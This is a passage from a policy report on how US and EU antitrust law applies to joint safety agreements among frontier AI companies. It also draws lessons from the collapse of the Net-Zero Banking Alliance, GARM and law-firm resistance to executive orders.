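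**Setting standards.** The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to judge a standards body's work under the rule of reason. If the body has notified the government of that work and loses a case over it, it pays only actual damages instead of triple. To qualify, it needs open procedures, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. A body run by three frontier companies would probably fail the balance test, which gives SAFA's founders a legal reason to offer seats to smaller companies and outside experts. The Act does not protect the companies that take part.

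**A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act** gives companies that follow its approved plan a defence against antitrust claims. The act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, lets the president sponsor agreements between competitors when conditions may threaten national defence. The attorney general must first find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. An agreement could probably cover a joint response to AI cyberattacks, and perhaps even a pause, but only if the president agreed to sponsor it.

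Employees have more freedom to coordinate than their employers do. Federal law largely exempts unions from antitrust claims when they pursue their members' own interests without acting jointly with businesses. A secretariat for AI employees should therefore not carry messages between the companies' managers, because a court could find that the companies used it to reach an agreement.

### The bill before Congress

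The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would add a new route. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The House received its own version the same day, with five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

The bill would let companies exchange information and help each other with certain AI dangers, including theft by China and other hostile states, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI to reduce those dangers. They would have to send the Justice Department written notice first, but would not need its permission.

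If a company were sued, it would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what it did had another purpose. That could be hard for a company that was already behind schedule and welcomed the delay. Even if it succeeded, the attorney general could ask a court to stop the agreement, but would have to show that the agreement was likely to make the dangers worse overall, for instance by helping a careless rival take the lead.

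The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), does not mention agreed delays. In it, Google endorsed the bill as a way to share threat intelligence and work on standards, and supporters ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Some of these supporters might like the bill less if companies used it to slow down.

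An earlier version gave officials more power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would have removed a company's protection if the attorney general or the FTC decided it was acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill drops the FTC's role and leaves those questions to a judge. This protects companies better against an official with a political grudge, but makes abuse slower to stop. Separately, Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

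The July bill would not clearly protect companies that jointly refused to supply AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, because its list of dangers does not include either as such. It also keeps companies' notices to the Justice Department secret from the public. Coalition members could publish their own notices, and should if they want people to believe that safety is the reason for a delay.

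If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Companies can therefore break it by sharing plans and then acting on what they learn, even if nobody promised anything. A single meeting can be enough. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and prohibited agreements are automatically void.

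Article 101(3) allows an agreement that restricts competition if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Companies could argue that an agreement on safety tests meets these conditions. They would struggle to defend a general slowdown, because it would delay technical progress and much of the benefit would go to the wider public rather than to the companies' customers.

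In 2023, the European Commission published guidelines that give companies some reassurance that they can agree on environmental standards without breaking competition law, as long as anyone can help write the standard, nobody has to adopt it, and each company remains free to exceed it. AI companies could reasonably copy these conditions, although the guidelines were not written for them.

European law can also punish rivals for agreeing to be less careful. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that agreed on a weak common test, and promised not to go beyond it, could be fined on the same grounds.

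### Six joint acts, from safest to riskiest

The table ranks six things frontier companies might do together. The ranking is a judgement about US law, and the details of a real agreement could change it.

| Joint act | Likely treatment in a US court | A safer version | Would the July bill cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a common test | Rule of reason, low risk | Let anyone comment on the test and use it | Mostly, for the listed dangers |
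| Sharing incident reports | Rule of reason, low risk unless reports reveal prices or release plans | An independent office removes commercial details first | Yes, for the listed dangers |
| Certifying auditors | Rule of reason, moderate risk if members exclude qualified firms | Published criteria and a right of appeal | Partly, but not a boycott of uncertified firms |
| Refusing the same contract terms | Possibly illegal *per se* as a boycott | Each company sets its own policy and decides alone | Mostly not |
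| Fixing a release delay | Probably illegal *per se* | Each company waits only for its own model to pass | Yes, with notice |
| Capping training | Very probably illegal *per se* | Ask Congress for a legal limit | Yes, with notice |

A published test comes first because customers and newcomers learn as much from it as the founders do. Rivals share incident reports with each other, and a careless report might reveal that a company's next model is six months late.

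Companies that agree to refuse the same contract terms risk breaking competition law, even if they see the refusal as a matter of conscience. In 1983, lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that this was an illegal boycott, even though higher fees might have given defendants better lawyers. AI companies that jointly refused to allow mass surveillance would have a better case, because they would be giving up money rather than demanding it. But they would still be competitors agreeing on the terms they offer a buyer.

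A joint negotiator for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February might have kept the companies united, but it would have exposed them to this risk. The customer was the US government, which prosecutes antitrust crimes and can itself sue for triple damages. An independent group, such as a professional society, could more safely publish a model clause that defines surveillance and autonomous weapons. Each company could then decide separately whether to use it. The lawyers would still have to make sure the group was not collecting promises from one company to show to the next.

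If three companies agree to wait 90 days before every release, customers wait even for a model that is obviously safe. If each company instead signs its own contract with an independent tester and releases its model when it passes, a careful company can still release before its rivals. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a fixed delay, but warns that it becomes riskier if one company's failed test also stops the others. A cap on training is worse than either because it restricts the research behind all later products, and a company cannot escape it by showing that its model is safe.

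### Does the industry need an exemption?

The case for one starts with the cooperation that lawyers already prevent. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had talked cautiously about how to detect foreign companies copying their models but had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. An article in Just Security argues that even when a flaw needs fixing within days, the law is too uncertain for a company's lawyers to let researchers simply call their counterparts. The article's writers helped to shape the bill, so they are not neutral, but the engineers' case and the risk of triple damages give any careful lawyer good reason to say no.

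There is also a precedent in cybersecurity. After the agencies' 2014 guidance failed to reassure companies, Congress passed a law in December 2015 that explicitly protects sharing information about cyber threats. The law probably legalised little that had been illegal, but it made clear that such sharing was allowed. Such protection can lapse, however. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in February 2026 Congress renewed the law only until the end of September.

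A further argument applies only to a slowdown. Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for defectors, would also prove an illegal agreement. If a coalition removes them to satisfy its lawyers, it is left with the kind of loose promise that companies have repeatedly broken.

Opponents answer that industries have often used safety as an excuse. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls, begun in 1953, to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the accusation. An exemption might have protected that programme. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request "a ruse".

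Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought existing law could handle genuine safety work if the agencies answered requests promptly. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the leading developers had shown they would not protect the public on their own. The Chamber represents businesses and did not name the experts it quoted, so their views are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

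The opponents seem to be right about most of what a standing body would do. Companies can publish tests, share incident reports and certify auditors under existing law, and clear guidance with a quick review procedure would probably remove much of the remaining fear. A narrow law on sharing information would do so more reliably, because it would also bind private plaintiffs, and it would do little harm to competition.

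An agreed slowdown is different, because no letter from an agency would protect it from a lawsuit like the one in September. Companies that want a slowdown need either an exemption or a law that orders all of them to slow down. Felstead considers a compulsory limit the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also bind a company that refused to join, whereas the Schiff and Banks bill would let each company stay out, or leave as soon as a rival did.

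## Preparing a coalition for political and legal pressure

A coalition can obey competition law and still fall apart when a government or a rich opponent targets its members. An advertisers' group closed in August 2024 within three days of being sued. The following winter, the six largest US banks left a climate alliance in less than five weeks. In the spring of 2025, nine large law firms made deals with President Trump to avoid punishment, although the four firms that sued instead all won their cases.

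### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Forty-three banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 under the UN Environment Programme. The Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections* reports that members promised to bring the carbon emissions behind their loans and investments to net zero by 2050, and to align their financing with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Each bank set its own interim targets. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

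The large US banks stayed in the coalition for two years after state officials began investigating them over their membership, but left soon after the 2024 election.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Attorneys general of 19 states demand documents from six large US banks |
| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the presidential election |
| 27 November 2024 | Texas and ten other states sue three asset managers, alleging that they conspired to reduce coal production |
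| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves the alliance |
| 20–31 December 2024 | Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| 2–7 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan leave |
| January 2025 | Canada's six largest banks leave |
| March 2025 | Japanese banks start to leave |
| April 2025 | The remaining members loosen the 1.5°C requirement |
| July–August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
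| 27 August 2025 | The alliance pauses its work and asks members to vote on its future |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance closes |

*Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (Argus Media, 2025) describes the April guidance as giving banks more flexibility, but it came three months after the last of the big American banks had left. Issuing it earlier probably would not have kept them. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that some US lawmakers alleged that membership itself breached antitrust rules, and loosening the coalition's rules would not have addressed that allegation.

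Suppose a bank gains 4 from membership in reputation and advice, loses 2 by following the rules, and loses 5 by being a target for American politicians. Overall, it loses 3 by staying. If the alliance scrapped all its rules, the bank would still lose 1. A bank with no American business already gains 2 by staying, so it doesn't need looser rules, which may make membership worth less to it.

The departures also made membership less valuable. Barclays said in August that most of the global banks had left and that the alliance no longer had the members to support Barclays' transition. The looser rules may have delayed a few exits, since HSBC stayed until July, but they could not bring back the banks that had made the alliance useful.

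UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that hosted the alliance, described the August vote as a change from a membership organisation to a set of guidance. Banks can still use that guidance, but they no longer have a joint promise. ESG Dive (2025) reports that an alliance of asset managers had already suspended its work in January after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left.

### The Global Alliance for Responsible Media

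The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association in Brussels, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to keep advertisements away from harmful material online. GARM wrote common definitions of categories such as hate speech and terrorism for advertisers and platforms to use. Membership was voluntary, and GARM maintained that each advertiser decided for itself where to spend. The social network X lost much of its advertising after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and the company blamed an illegal boycott.

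SiliconANGLE's *Advertising coalition disbands after lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X* (2024) describes a congressional hearing in July 2024 on "collusion" in GARM. X sued the federation and several large advertisers on 6 August, and by 9 August the federation had announced that GARM would close. In its closing statement, quoted by CNN (2024), GARM called itself "a small, not-for-profit initiative" and said the allegations had drained its finances. Marketing Week's *WFA makes 'difficult decision' to discontinue GARM following X lawsuit* reports that GARM did not have the money to fight the case.

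Bicheno (2024) notes in *GARM capitulates in the face of antitrust scrutiny* that most commentators had thought X's case weak. The federation stayed open to contest the lawsuit. In March 2026, 19 months after GARM closed, Jane Boyle, a federal judge in Texas, dismissed it because X had not shown the kind of injury that antitrust law covers.

GARM had little money, but the federation says that its members account for about 90% of the world's marketing spending, so they could easily have paid for lawyers. However, X was choosing whom to sue, and a member that publicly paid for GARM's defence might have made itself a more likely target. X later added companies such as Nestlé, Lego and Shell to the case, and dropped Unilever after the two reached an agreement.

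### The law firms

The law firms faced the same choice as a coalition's members, although they were not in one. President Trump issued orders against firms that had represented or employed his opponents. The Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* lists the penalties, which included suspending lawyers' security clearances, restricting their access to federal buildings, and requiring government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firm.

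| Firm | Date of order, 2025 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | 6 March | Sued on 11 March |
| Paul Weiss | 14 March | Settled on 20 March for $40 million |
| Jenner & Block | 25 March | Sued on 28 March |
| WilmerHale | 27 March | Sued on 28 March |
| Skadden | None | Settled on 28 March for $100 million |
| Willkie Farr and Milbank | None | Settled on 1 and 2 April for $100 million each |
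| Susman Godfrey | 9 April | Sued on 11 April |
| Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, A&O Shearman and Simpson Thacher | None | Settled on 11 April for $125 million each |
| Cadwalader | None | Settled on 11 April for $100 million |

The nine firms that settled promised a total of $940 million in free legal work. Paul Weiss argued that its $40 million was small compared with the clients and lawyers it could have lost. Axios' *As Big Law folds to Trump, some D.C. firms are fighting* (2025) observes that as more firms gave in, the president obtained larger concessions with less leverage. The eight firms that settled later promised an average of $112.5 million, almost three times as much as Paul Weiss, although none of them had received an order.

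The firms that sued won in court. Judge Howell (2025), in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, struck down the first order on 2 May, and three other judges had done the same for the remaining firms by the end of June. In the last of these rulings, *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Judge Loren AliKhan noted that every court to consider a challenge had permanently blocked the order in full.

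More than 500 firms signed a joint brief supporting Perkins Coie in April 2025, but none of the 20 largest US firms by revenue did. The two largest, Kirkland and Latham, settled a week later. Some partners at big firms acted through a separate organisation, Law Firm Partners United, which filed a brief that June in a related case about a lawyer who had lost his security clearance, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*.

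Bloomberg Government's *Trump Rattles Top Law Firms Before Bowing Out of Court Fight* (2026) reports that the Justice Department moved to drop its four appeals on 2 March 2026. The department changed its mind the next day, and the D.C. Circuit let it continue the appeals. Law firms filed another joint brief in April, *Brief of Amici Curiae Law Firms in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees and Affirmance* (2026), and three judges heard the case on 14 May. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* said a ruling was likely within weeks, but as of early December it was unclear whether the court had ruled.

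The law firms that settled remained under pressure. On 1 July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed 14 firms for their communications about the executive orders and the deals, and for testimony from their leaders, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DOJ Subpoenas 14 Law Firms Over Trump Executive Orders and Deals*. All nine firms that had settled received a subpoena. Some feared that if they resisted, they would get the executive order they had settled to avoid, as Masnick (2026) recounts in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*.

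Settling did not ruin the firms either. At least 11 large companies moved work away from them, but Best Law Firms' *Trump's Campaign Against Big Law Isn't Over* reports that several of the firms expected strong financial results for 2025. Four of the firms also continued to represent important clients in lawsuits against the administration, according to Reuters journalists Thomas and Scarcella. Latham, for example, acted for the wind power company Ørsted.

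### Why members gave way

Fear of losing clients explains the law firms' behaviour better than it explains the banks'. A client dropped Paul Weiss within days of the order, Fortune (2025) reported, and the firm's chairman told staff that rivals were trying to take its clients and lawyers. But the firms that sued also feared losing clients. Perkins Coie told the court that its 15 largest clients, which supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue, held or competed for government contracts. The kind of work a firm did probably affected whether it sued. Susman Godfrey only litigates, and its clients may like a firm that fights, while companies that hire Kirkland or Simpson Thacher to arrange a merger need the government's approval.

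Legal exposure was decisive for GARM and mattered to the banks, which faced state investigations and an antitrust allegation. It explains little about the law firms. Paul Weiss settled eight days after a judge blocked much of the Perkins Coie order on 12 March, so its leaders already knew they would have a good chance in court.

The banks seem to have worried about being among the last to leave. The six American banks left over 32 days, and each exit made the remaining banks easier to single out. All six had seen the same election result and Texas lawsuit, so the timing alone doesn't prove that one exit led to another. Barclays provided better evidence when it named the other departures as its reason for leaving. Law firms that waited to make a deal faced a higher price than the first firm did.

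Weak conviction is the hardest explanation to test, because a member that leaves early may care less about the cause or may have more to lose. Some banks' commitment was evidently weak before any pressure began, and the German bank GLS left the alliance in early 2023 because other members were still financing fossil fuels. The law firms had never promised to defend one another.

The most useful pattern for organisers is that firms tended to sue once an executive order had hit them, but to settle when they only feared one. Four of the five firms hit by an order sued. Another eight settled without an order, in response to a threat or the fear of one. Skadden settled after learning that an order was coming, Fortune reported. A firm that the government has already punished has less left to protect and something specific to challenge in court. AI suppliers behaved in much the same way in 2026,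 when Anthropic sued over its designation and companies that had not been targeted signed the Pentagon's terms. A coalition should therefore expect to lose the members who have not yet been attacked, and concentrate its help on them.

### Whether these bodies deserved to fail

Many Republicans thought the banking alliance should never have existed. In their view, banks with 40% of the industry's assets were deciding energy policy together, without a vote, by choosing who could borrow. This is a serious objection to any coalition that controls something people cannot easily get elsewhere, but it assumes that the alliance had a large effect on lending. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) found that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut lending to polluting industries more than other banks had. If that is right, the alliance did little to harm oil companies or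 help the climate. That may explain the mixed reactions to its closure, even among campaigners, that Gayle (2025) reports in *Banking industry's net zero alliance shuts down amid faltering climate commitments*.

GARM's own emails strengthened its critics' case. In messages published by the congressional committee, GARM's head appeared to connect the group's work with Twitter's loss of revenue. Judge Boyle ruled that X did not have an antitrust claim, but the emails were still unwise. A body that defines hate speech for a whole industry needs both advertisers and platforms to trust its definitions, and platforms had less reason to trust GARM's if its staff seemed pleased when one of them lost money.

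The complaint against the law firms was mainly about their clients, employees and diversity programmes. Four judges rejected it as a reason for punishment.

AI companies could face either of the stronger objections. A joint refusal to sell to the military resembles the banks' alliance as its critics saw it, and a safety tester whose staff campaign against one company resembles GARM. A coalition can prepare by keeping its purpose narrow and telling its staff not to comment on individual companies outside published findings. Opponents may still attack it, but fewer neutral people will agree with them.

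### Six precautions

Organisers have tried some of the obvious precautions, with mixed results. Others rest only on reasoning from these cases.

| Precaution | Case behind it | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal defence fund | GARM could not afford to fight | Not in these cases, though unions have long kept strike funds |
| Notice before leaving | Six US banks left in 32 days | Yes, in treaties between states |
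| Quorum rule | Barclays left because most global banks had gone | Not in these cases |
| Members in several countries | Canadian, Japanese and European banks followed the Americans | Yes, and it was not enough |
| Technical services kept apart | GARM's standards work ended with GARM | Partly, when the banks' guidance outlived their alliance |
| Plan for the day a member is singled out | Paul Weiss settled alone within six days | Only in parts |

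A coalition has to raise the money for a legal defence fund before anyone sues. Suppose a lawsuit costs $5 million a year for three years. The Frontier Model Forum's six members pay about $3 million a year in total, so saving $15 million would take five years even if they spent nothing on other work. A single payment of $2.5 million from each member would cover it, which is a small sum for companies of their size. An independent trustee should hold the fund, and members who leave should not get their share back, so that the fund doesn't shrink as the pressure grows.

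The law firms pooled some of their defence. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026) reports that one lawyer, Paul Clement, argued the appeal for all four. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, also sued in its own name, so no firm had to put its name to that suit. Bloomberg Government's *ABA's Trump 'Law Firm Intimidation' Suit Gets Greenlight* (2026) reports that a judge let the case proceed in the spring of 2026. But the July subpoenas grew out of the same lawsuit, so a collective defence can draw in members who had hoped to stay out.

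**A notice period** gives the other members time to respond before one leaves. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state must give three months' notice and state its reasons. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw, but after talks with the United States it suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The notice period delayed its departure by ten years, until 2003. A company under investigation for belonging to a coalition will want to remove its name immediately, and a rule preventing that would discourage others from joining. It makes more sense to let the company remove its name at once but require it to keep paying fees, accepting inspections and reporting incidents for six more months.

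With a quorum rule, the banks would have known how many departures their alliance could survive. It still had well over 100 members in the spring of 2025, but each bank had to judge for itself whether that was enough. Members could agree in advance to suspend their joint promise if membership fell below a certain number and revive it if enough returned, so that the organisation could continue in the meantime. Such a rule offers little protection when the same threat reaches every member.

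Members in several countries help a coalition only if they can ignore the government applying the pressure. HSBC, Barclays and UBS have their headquarters in Europe but do business in the United States, and all three left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. The German reinsurer Munich Re had left a similar alliance of insurers in 2023, citing antitrust risks. The location of the coalition's own office matters even less, since X sued the World Federation of Advertisers, which is based in Brussels, in a Texas court. A coalition of AI companies should count the members that earn little in the United States, rather than those with a foreign address. There may be no such members among frontier companies, so the coalition may have to rely on universities, foreign governments or customers abroad for that independence.

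Technical services should belong to a separate organisation with its own staff, bank account and board. If the Frontier Model Forum took a position on autonomous weapons and a government attacked it, the members could also lose the exchange through which they warn each other about jailbreaks. The banks' guidance survived because it was a set of documents that anyone could go on using. An exchange of warnings is more fragile because it stops when the people who run it lose their jobs. Separation protects the technical work, but defending the contested position still requires its own money and lawyers.

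**A plan for the day one member is singled out** matters because the first days decide so much. Most of it can be ready in advance:

1. A law firm that the coalition has already hired asks a court for an emergency order. Perkins Coie obtained one the day after it sued.
2. The defence fund starts to pay the member's legal costs automatically, so nervous colleagues cannot delay the money by calling for a vote.
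3. The coalition files a joint brief from a prepared draft. The law firms' brief for Perkins Coie came 29 days after the order, and four firms had settled by then.
4. Every member tells the coalition's lawyers within two days whether it has received a similar threat, because the members who have only been threatened are the likeliest to give in.
5. A member that settles publishes the terms. The law firms' deals remained so vague that experts doubted they were valid contracts, according to WBHM's *Trump's deals with law firms*, and other firms could not tell what giving in would really involve.

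Competition law bars rivals from agreeing to divide up a market, so other law firms could not jointly promise not to take Paul Weiss's clients or lawyers, which would have helped it most. AI companies face the same problem when a government cancels one company's contract and offers it to the others. Each company can still decide independently, before any crisis, not to bid for work that a government has taken from a rival as punishment. It can also publish that policy so that its staff can hold the company to it.
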